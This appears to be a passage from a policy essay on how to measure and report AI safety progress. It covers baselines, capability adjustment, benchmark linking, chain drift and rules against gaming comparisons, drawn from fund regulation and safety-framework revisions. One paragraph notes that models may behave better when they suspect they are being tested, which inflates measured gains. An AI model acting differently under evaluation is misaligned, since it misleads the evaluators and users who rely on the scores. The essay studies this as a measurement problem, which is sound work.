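A system's test score can also change because the requests change. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to attribute a change in a model's performance to shifts in its data. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects this kind of work to the Oaxaca-Blinder method, which economists use to explain differences between groups. When applied to a pay gap, the method separates the part due to differences in workers' characteristics, such as experience, from the part due to different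 pay for the same characteristics.

A chatbot's harmful-answer rate can be split in the same way. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 30% of difficult requests and 5% of easy ones. If a fifth of requests are difficult, its overall rate is 10%. If that share later grows to two-fifths, the overall rate rises to 15%, although the chatbot answers each kind of request as well as before.

### What happens when a model is gone

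The four-cell method needs the old models, and companies retire them. Saved answers are enough only if the requests haven't changed.

If one of the four scores is missing, the evaluator has to estimate it. Suppose nobody can run the developer's old chatbot against the rival's new one. If the evaluator assumes that effects add in log-odds, the other three scores imply a win rate of about 67% for that pairing, when the true figure is 62%. Using the estimate lowers the averaged own effect from 6 points to less than 4. Because the assumption rules out an interaction in log-odds, this method can't test for one.

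Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, measured the size of such errors on coding tests. A coding agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries. Bulut predicted how well a model would do in a scaffold from that model's results in other scaffolds and other models' results in that scaffold. The predictions were off by an average of 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Errors of that size are small enough for choosing between very different agents, but too large to isolate an own effect of 4 points.

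### Published attempts at attribution

The published method most similar to the four-cell method also comes from coding. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for cases on SWE-bench Verified where two models had each run in the same two scaffolds. They tested whether the gap between the scaffolds depended on the model, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 500 tasks at random. This dependence was statistically significant in six of nine cases, even after correcting for the nine comparisons.

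In some cases, a scaffold that worked well for one model worked poorly for another. According to Bulut, a scaffold from the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but gave GPT-4o only 26%, compared with 38% to 39% from two other scaffolds. An order-averaged effect for EPAM's scaffold would describe neither model well. Safety scores could have the same problem if, for example, a filter stops one model's harmful answers but has little effect on another's.

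These data come from a public leaderboard, where teams choose their own combinations of scaffold and model, so the effects may not be causal. The labels are also unreliable. Liu and colleagues found three submissions that combined EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

Bulut split the differences in agents' ability across the whole leaderboard into parts for the model, the scaffold and the particular pair:

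| Runs included | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is the least trustworthy because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a strong model and a strong scaffold appear only together, their effects can't be separated, and the split depends largely on the statistical method's starting assumptions. The second row avoids this problem but covers only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the scaffold's share could plausibly be from 2% to 39%. Two faulty result files would have raised the variation attributed to the model-scaffold pair more than fivefold if Bulut hadn't removed them.

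*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports much smaller figures from a cleaner experiment, in which three models each attempted 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3%. These shares are small because the total variation includes differences between easy and hard tasks, which explained 32%. The model explained about nine times as much variation as the scaffold, a ratio close to Bulut's result for Terminal-Bench.

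Neither figure limits how much a scaffold can change a single score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. A share of variation across many cases is a poor guide to any one case, as with the claim that policy explains 90% of a pension fund's returns.

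*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes the effects of the model and the scaffold as "not cleanly separable". The scaffold limits which solutions an agent can try, and the model determines how well it uses them. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates variation between repeated runs from the interaction between model and scaffold. This helps because a pair tested only once can look unusual by chance.

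### Better algorithms or more computing power?

Researchers have also applied the Shapley method to AI progress over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a formula to about 230 models to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger models, more data and better algorithms. About 81% of the improvement from a 2012 neural network to GPT-3 came from larger models and more data, and about 19% from better algorithms. Across all the comparisons, algorithms contributed between 5% and 40%.

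*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests why such a split depends heavily on convention. It tested algorithms individually and estimated that 88% of the efficiency gains it could account for came from two innovations that help more as computing power grows. If so, much of the progress comes from the interaction between algorithms and computing power, and the Shapley method divides that shared progress between the two.

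The choice of baseline can even determine whether any progress appears. The same paper considers a series of modern models trained with more computing power each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs, an older type of neural network, grows by about 63% a year. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models, stays at a factor of two, so its growth rate is zero. Both results are correct, because LSTMs fall further behind transformers as computing power grows. A system's own effect, measured against one weak, old baseline, may therefore be a poor guide to progress relative to current systems.

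### Adjusting for general capability

A safety score can also rise because a model became more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) studied how often this happens. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and put each test on a common scale. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, and used it as each model's capability score. It captured 71% of the variation. Finally, they compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on various safety tests, where a higher score always meant safer:

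| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | +0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | +0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
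| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. The choice of formula also mattered. They used two measures of how well models' confidence matched their accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy, while the other measure had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right.

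A correlation shows that a test is open to this problem, but it doesn't adjust any model's score. The natural next step is a regression across many models:

safety score = *a* + *b* × capability + residual

The residual is how much safer a model is than its capability predicts. It has the same form as alpha, with capability in place of the index's return and *b* in place of beta. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) calculates a similar residual for individual models by predicting their science test scores from their coding test scores. Using a residual as a safety score goes beyond this, and the case for it is weaker than the case for the four-cell method.

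The main difficulty is that capability can itself make a model safer. Suppose the regression predicts a safety score of 40 + 0.5 × capability. A medical chatbot with a capability of 60 has a predicted score of 70 and an actual score of 73, so its residual is +3. Its successor has a capability of 80, a predicted score of 80 and an actual score of 79, so its residual is −1. The successor gives patients better advice because it knows more medicine, yet its adjusted score is 4 points lower.

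The error is worse when capability makes a model more dangerous. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% on hacking without filters and 81.0% as released. If a regression had predicted the unfiltered score, the released version would get 9.5 points of credit for safety, even though it is far better at hacking than its predecessor. The residual is a reasonable measure of the developer's effort, but the risk to people depends on the model's total ability to do harm.

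Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should often focus on problems that won't disappear as models become more capable. That is sensible advice about where to spend research money, but a safety gain can be real even if it came from greater capability. They also acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good.

A regression also removes too little of capability's effect if the capability tests are noisy. If a fifth of the variation in measured capability is error, the estimated slope falls from 0.5 to 0.4. For a model whose true capability is 20 points above average, the regression then predicts a gain of 8 points when capability alone produces 10, so the model gets about 2 points of undeserved credit.

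### Newer evidence on capability adjustment

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested capability adjustment on AI agents. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety tests and measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of each safety ranking that capability predicted, and checked whether the remaining parts were related to each other.

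In the one strong relationship that remained, models that completed fewer harmful tasks on the AgentHarm test also resisted jailbreaks better than their capability predicted. The correlation was 0.72, with a wide 95% range of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this is good evidence that the residual contains more than noise, but weak evidence that it measures safety in general.

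Most other results depended on the choice of models. Among the original 21 models, more capable ones did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). Among 40 models the correlation was −0.16, which is too uncertain to show a real change. An apparent conflict between two safety tests (correlation −0.64 among seven models) disappeared when the sample grew to 18. A developer could therefore improve a model's residual by choosing which other models to put in the regression, much as a fund manager can improve alpha by choosing the index.

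The results also depended on the scoring formula. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when the score counted both safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when it counted only the safe ones. Under the official formula, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. No adjustment for capability can fix this more basic flaw.

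Unlike the tests that reward capability, AgentHarm favours less capable agents, because an agent that tries to cause harm and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models but correctly recognised only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge. Its AgentHarm result might reflect incompetence as much as restraint. Adjusting for knowledge may not correct this, since answering exam questions and completing tasks with tools are different abilities.

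### Linking scores from different tests

The four-cell method keeps the test fixed, but a test becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach full marks. To compare models across several generations of tests, evaluators need something that links the tests, such as shared questions or models scored on more than one test.

Suppose an old chatbot handles 73% of dangerous requests safely on test A, and its successor handles 62% safely on the newer test B. A third, older model, which the evaluator has kept unchanged, scores 73% on A and 50% on B. In log-odds, this model's score drops from 1.0 to 0, so B is harder by 1.0. The successor's 62% on B is 0.5 in log-odds, which becomes 1.5 on A's scale, or about 82%, so the successor improved on the old chatbot's 73% despite its lower raw score.

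The calculation assumes that B is harder by the same amount for every model, and it combines the errors of four scores. If each test had 200 requests, the improvement of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.3, so it could be due to chance. Using several unchanged models to link the tests would help.

Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for exams, applies the same idea to individual questions. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

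1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

If the sets of questions that models answer overlap enough, evaluators can estimate every model's ability and every question's difficulty together. A change in a model's estimated ability then measures its own effect on a common scale, without comparing it to a particular rival. Bulut used this approach to separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds.

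Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to whole tests. The work came from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI uses the approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is

score = σ(slope × (model's capability − test's difficulty))

where σ is the S-shaped curve in the previous formula, and the slope is steep if a test's questions are all about equally hard. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, leaving out models with results on three tests or fewer because these provide few links. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

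This is an established way to track capability, but it has limits even for that purpose. It gives each model a single number, so it can't capture differences between skills. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on coding and worse on a test of recognising places. Scores from outside sources often came from different scaffolds. The method probably overestimates how hard the newest tests are, because few models have done well on them yet. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant rate, their method for detecting a sudden acceleration gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

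A single scale for safety would be harder to justify. Wang and colleagues found that three agent-safety tests ranked the same 18 models differently, and a standard check showed no common factor behind the scores. Linking those tests on one scale would mean treating resistance to hidden instructions and refusal to help criminals as the same quality. Linking successive versions of one safety test is easier to defend, because the versions are at least meant to measure the same thing.

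### Chain drift

Linking each test to the next creates a problem that statisticians know from measuring inflation. Suppose shoppers buy 20 loaves of bread at $1 and 10 boxes of detergent at $2. In a sale, detergent costs $1 and they buy 40 boxes. Then the price returns to $2. A chained index compares each period with the one before, using the quantities from the earlier period:

- Before the sale to the sale: (20 × $1 + 10 × $1) / (20 × $1 + 10 × $2) = 0.75
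- The sale to after the sale: (20 × $1 + 40 × $2) / (20 × $1 + 40 × $1) = 1.67

Multiplying the two gives 1.25, so the index shows 25% inflation even though every price is back where it started. An index that compared the last period directly with the first would show no inflation. Better formulas reduce this error, called chain drift, but *What is chain drift?* (2023), a blog post on work by the economist Erwin Diewert, describes how it can persist when buyers return slowly to their old habits after a sale.

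Comparisons between AI models can drift in a similar way because win rates need not be transitive. Suppose chatbot A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, perhaps because each is good at different requests. Adding the log-odds of the three results implies that A would beat an identical copy of itself 77% of the time. A developer that reports only wins over its previous model could announce an improvement at every release and end up with a model no better than its first. The four-cell method avoids this because it tests each pairing directly, but its result applies only to the rival used in the test.

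Random errors accumulate as well. If each link between tests has an independent standard error of 0.2 in log-odds, nine links have a combined standard error of 0.6, because independent errors grow with the square root of the number of links. A bias in the same direction at every link adds up in proportion to the number of links, so a bias of 0.1 per link becomes 0.9. If an evaluator runs one unchanged model on every test, they can compare the last test directly with the first, as long as that model's scores stay well away from 0% and 100%.

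Statisticians who measure prices face the same choice. Klick explains in *Measurement of Chain Drift in the Chained CPI‐U* that an index with a fixed starting point may avoid drift, but its weights can become less representative of what people buy. *CPI Theory Chapter 1 Introduction* (2023) notes that statisticians use multilateral indexes, which compare many periods at once, to solve the problem. Ho and colleagues' approach is similar because it fits all models and tests together instead of adding one link at a time.

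*Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a study by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found only small amounts of drift between 1999 and 2017. One test for drift is to end the chain with the starting prices and check whether the index returns to its starting value. An AI evaluator could do the same by adding the first model to the end of the chain as if it were a new release. If the model's new score differs from its original score by more than chance would explain, the chain has drifted.

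### Errors that stay in the own effect

All of these calculations start from test scores, so they can't correct a score that misrepresents the model. If an evaluator tested Claude Opus 4.5 first in the standard scaffold and later in Claude Code, the own effect would be 9.5 points even though the model hadn't changed. If Claude Code is part of the product, that gain is real for its users, but it shouldn't count as an improvement in the model. Unequal testing effort distorts the own effect in the same way.

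Rerunning every test with equal effort is the obvious remedy, but outsiders often can't confirm that they are testing the same model. Wang and colleagues warn that repeating their tests depends on commercial services whose exact version researchers can't fully control. If a company updates an "old" model without announcing it, that model's rerun scores will partly reflect the update.

A similar error arises if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. If a new chatbot suspects this more often than the old one did, the four-cell method would show an improvement that users never see, and running more requests would only make that false result more precise. Adjusting for capability could remove some of the error if more capable models are more suspicious, but it would also remove real improvements that come with capability.

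## Which rules make a baseline harder to exploit, and what do they cost?

A calculation can split a change in a relative score correctly and still mislead readers if the developer picked the baseline after seeing the results or tested it badly. Rules can take away some of that freedom. Each rule below removes one advantage that a developer has over the people who read its results:

| Rule | What the developer can no longer do | Main cost |
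|---|---|---|
| Name the baseline before testing | Pick it after seeing the scores | The named baseline goes stale |
| Keep past comparisons fixed | Replace old results with more flattering ones | Old mistakes stay in the record |
| Publish every change | Weaken a commitment without readers noticing | Someone has to list and judge each change |
| Have an outsider choose and run the baseline | Pick an easy rival or test it harder than its own model | Access, money and time |
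| Report absolute and relative results together | Hide a bad result behind a worse one | Absolute risk is hard to estimate |
| Cap total risk across developers | Add risk because others do | Someone has to estimate the total and divide it up |

### Naming the baseline in advance

In the earlier example, picking the worst-looking of five equally good rivals as the baseline gained the developer 1.9 points. Naming the baseline before testing has almost no downside, but it removes that gain only if the developer doesn't already know the rivals' scores. A developer usually knows how its last model behaved, so it could name a flattering baseline a year ahead.

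A stronger safeguard is a standing rule. A developer could commit to comparing every release with its direct predecessor and with the most capable model that anyone can download, whatever the results. Some comparisons would still be flattering, because a model looks safer when its predecessor was unsafe, but the developer couldn't switch baselines to avoid an unflattering one.

Fixed baselines also become outdated, as AlpacaEval's first reference model did. An evaluator can run the old and new baselines side by side for a few releases before dropping the old one, but this requires testing an extra model each time.

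### Requiring everyone to use a broad baseline

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went further and restricted which index a fund can choose. It already required each fund to show an "appropriate broad-based" index. The SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports for Mutual Funds and Exchange-Traded Funds* (2022) tightened the definition, so that the index must represent the overall domestic or international market for shares or bonds. Indexes of "growth", "value" or small companies don't qualify. A fund that buys American healthcare companies has to show an index of the whole American share market, though it can add a healthcare index.

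The SEC relied partly on a study of how investors read performance graphs. Investors found a fund significantly less attractive when the graph showed a single index that had beaten it, and they responded to relative performance whether the index was broad or narrow. A rule that required only a narrow index could encourage gaming if funds can more easily find a narrow index they outperformed than a broad one. The SEC also kept its requirement that an index from a company affiliated with the fund be "widely recognized and used", because an affiliate might manipulate the index to help the fund.

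Many fund companies objected, reasonably, that investors learn little from comparing a specialised fund with a broad index. Suppose small companies return 11% in a year when the whole market returns 8%, and a small-company fund returns 9%. The fund beats the required index by 1 point while trailing small companies by 2. The required index is harder to manipulate than a baseline the manager chooses, but it fits a specialised fund less well. Showing both baselines is a reasonable compromise.

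The new definition still leaves some choice. According to the SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), an index of Asia excluding Japan or an index of the national market for tax-exempt municipal bonds could qualify.

Funds had to comply from July 24, 2024, and the rule changed what they publish. *What the Tailored Shareholder Report Rules Get Right—and What They Miss*, from the fund industry's trade association, ICI, reports on its 2025 survey of companies with 79% of fund assets. More than 90% of those companies, with over 2,000 funds between them, had added new broad indexes just to comply and kept their old ones. ICI complains of extra licensing fees and more confusing reports. It has an interest in lighter rules, and its figures cover compliance and cost but don't measure whether investors now choose better funds.

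The AI equivalent would be a small set of public models that every developer tests alongside its own, in addition to any baseline it prefers. This would make developers' results easier to compare. But weak models will nearly always look safe on a hacking test next to the strongest public ones, so a tailored comparison would still be useful.

### Keeping the old comparison

A definition of "broad" restricts which index a fund may use, but doesn't by itself determine which years the fund may apply it to. Mullally and Rossi's proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog would determine this by having funds compare past returns only with the index they cited at the time.

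In the earlier example, a fund earned 6.0% a year, trailed an index that earned 6.5%, and switched to one that earned 5.8%. Suppose those returns continue for two more years. If the fund's whole ten-year record is compared with the new index, the fund appears 0.2 points ahead. Under the proposal, eight of the ten years still count at 6.5% and two at 5.8%, which averages about 6.4%, so the fund is about 0.4 points behind. The fund would appear ahead only if the new index kept doing badly for eight years after the switch.

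The proposal burdens honest funds fairly little because they can still change their index for the future. In ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Loophole Lets Funds Mislead Investors on Performance* (2022), Morningstar strategist Robby Greengold says that funds don't change their index often and may have good reasons when they do, such as a new investment approach. Mullally and Rossi's count also suggests that changes are infrequent. If 1,050 funds averaged 2.27 changes each, they made about 2,400 changes in 13 years. Across all 2,870 funds, that is roughly one change per fund every 16 years, or somewhat more often if some funds didn't exist for the whole period.

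For AI, a strict version of the rule would preserve errors. If last year's judge missed a third of the baseline's harmful answers, the recorded comparison is wrong, and the developer should print the corrected figure next to the original and explain the difference. This makes reports longer, which regulators worry about. One commenter suggested that funds replacing an optional statistic should keep showing the old one for another year to prevent cherry-picking. The SEC declined, mainly because the reports would get longer and more complex.

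### Can readers tell what changed?

Requiring developers to announce changes helps only if readers can learn from the announcement what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested this on safety frameworks, which contain many of the thresholds and baselines that developers later apply to their models.

Zhu collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's own account of its revisions, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which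 direction.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account. The other four were all from xAI, which published none.

| Revision | Material changes | Identified | Partly identified | Not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
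| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

"Partly identified" means the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Under a strict standard, which counts partly identified changes as silent, 64% of material changes were silent ((134 + 118) / 392). Under a lenient standard, which doesn't count them as silent, the figure was 30%.

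One of the partly identified changes concerned the baseline in Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. The company had described the threshold as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version read only "from historical rates". In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the new wording dropped the example of a doubling and the years to compare with. Zhu also found that developers had replaced some files without changing the version number. In one, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones.

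Long explanations didn't help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words and fully identified a third of the changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to do better, although eight pairs are too few to be sure.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to about 48% of all material changes.

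Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the gap nearly disappeared (33% against 30%). Developers therefore mentioned the relevant topic about equally often in both cases, but they were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker. The pattern held in seven of the eight pairs, though four of those pairs contained four or fewer strengthenings. It doesn't prove that developers intended to hide anything, since, as Zhu notes, the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about what they have added.

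### How reliable the figures are

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and further Claude models repeated the work as a check. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether an account identified a change fully, partly or not at all was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

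Most of these disagreements were about the line between "identified" and "partly identified". On the sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's. The lenient rate moved much more during the study, falling from 53% to 30% after a re-examination reclassified many changes from "not identified" to "partly identified". Counting sections of a framework instead of single commitments also lowers the strict rate, to 49%. "Half to two-thirds" is therefore a safer summary than 64%.

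Zhu also had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether developers are worse at this than, say, banks or drug companies. But readers can check the individual examples, because Zhu published both versions of the text.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to review their framework at least once a year (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. One maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

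The European Union's Code of Practice is somewhat more demanding. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months, attach a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

Neither requires a list of every changed commitment. A developer can justify a revision at length, as Anthropic did for version 3.0, without identifying most of what changed. In Zhu's data, the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but the rates show no sign of improvement.

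Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, would meet this requirement. Software can produce one in seconds, and Anthropic already publishes them for most of its revisions, though not for its largest. In one of these smaller revisions, which the study traced in full, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries published with it omitted two under the strict standard.

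A redline alone can be hard to use. The one Zhu traced contained 15 separate edits, six of them editorial, and didn't show whether two of the five material changes made the policy stricter or looser. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly every line. A list that labels each change as stricter or looser is more useful, but the labeling takes judgment, and a developer might describe a weakening as a clarification. Publishing both would let readers check the list against the redline.

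Old versions also have to remain available because, as Zhu points out, an auditor who has only the current text takes every silent change as the new baseline. Anthropic has a separate compliance document with an itemised changelog, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers couldn't check the changelog against them. Keeping old files online costs less than almost any other safeguard.

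### Letting an outsider run the comparison

These publication rules don't reveal unequal testing. The developer that attacked an identical rival chatbot ten times as hard as its own could have named that baseline in advance, kept it fixed, published both scores, and still reported a 16-point lead. The lead disappears when an outsider tests both models with the same effort.

The outsider needs access to every model in the comparison, including old ones, and sometimes to versions without safeguards. Developers may reasonably worry about leaks and delays. If access is voluntary, a developer can also withhold it, as Anthropic did by not submitting Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. If the developer pays the tester and can replace it, the tester has a reason to choose a baseline the developer likes. The SEC's restriction on affiliated indexes addresses the same conflict of interest.

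The cost would fall more heavily on small organisations. One commenter told the SEC that small funds found it harder to meet the standard for affiliated indexes and might be hurt more by the cost of licensing a well-known index. A fixed charge for outside testing would similarly burden a start-up more than Google. Limiting the testing requirement to large developers, as California does with its requirement for framework revisions, would reduce this problem but leave dangerous models from small developers untested.

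### Showing both numbers

Fund reports already combine absolute and relative results. They must include a graph of what $10,000 invested in the fund and in its index would have become, so investors can see when a fund lost money, even if the index lost more. AI developers could do the same with almost no extra work by publishing the harmful-answer rates for the model and its baseline, along with the number of requests, instead of only a percentage improvement.

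Anthropic's policy goes further by requiring the company to report absolute risk even when it relies on marginal risk. This is much harder than reporting two test scores, because the company has to turn scores into an estimate of harm.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to estimate the expected damage from a scenario. Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Suppose 100 groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If an AI system doubles both the attempts and the success rate, the expected damage rises to $40 million a year.

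Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor, based partly on how well a model does on tests. A computer then draws thousands of random values from those ranges and multiplies them to get a range for the total damage. This keeps the large uncertainty visible. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the total could be about nine times too high or too low. (On a logarithmic scale, four equal independent errors combine to twice the size of one, and 3² = 9.) The $40 million estimate would have a range of roughly $4 million to $360 million.

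Researchers have tested the method most extensively on cyberattacks, where damage is fairly easy to express in dollars. It isn't meant for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that there is little data on harm AI has caused, so researchers can't yet check most of the estimates against real events. Because experts are scarce, the project also explores using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with human experts' answers.

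### A limit on total risk

A cap on the combined risk from all developers is the only rule in the table that directly stops risk from growing through many small steps, but it is also the hardest to apply. When estimates of that risk range from $4 million to $360 million, a regulator couldn't tell whether developers had exceeded a cap of $100 million.

Risk budgets offer a formal way to set such a limit, at least for a single system. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm:

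*R* = Σ (harm from outcome) × (probability of outcome)

A 1% chance of $1 billion in damage and a 10% chance of $10 million give a risk of $11 million. Banerjee and Raju divide a system's risk into parts for its data, hardware and models, give each part a budget, and require that

*R*(data) + *R*(hardware) + *R*(models) ≤ *B*(data) + *B*(hardware) + *B*(models)

The system estimates these parts continuously from the AI's behaviour and adjusts its use of each component to stay within budget. Under this formula, one part can exceed its budget if another uses less. Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees, but only under stated assumptions. Somebody still has to specify how bad each outcome is and how much risk is acceptable, which are the main things governments and developers disagree about.

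Extending such a budget from the parts of one system to a whole industry would create another problem, because developers' risks overlap. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with either of two models and gains nothing from using both. The total risk is 10%, but each model's marginal risk is zero because the attacker could use the other, which is also why neither model would meet Meta's threshold. The Shapley method would assign 5% to each, which adds up to the right total, but it requires estimates of the risk with neither model and with each one alone.

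The regulator would also have to decide how to divide the allowance among developers. Basing shares on past risk would reward the most careless developers, and equal shares would shrink whenever a new company entered the market.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from other industries that safety risks should be reduced until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Applying it requires neither a rival as a baseline nor an estimate of the total. A developer couldn't meet this standard just by being safer than a dangerous competitor. But somebody would have to decide what is reasonably practicable, and a developer that wanted to do less would probably point to what its competitors do.
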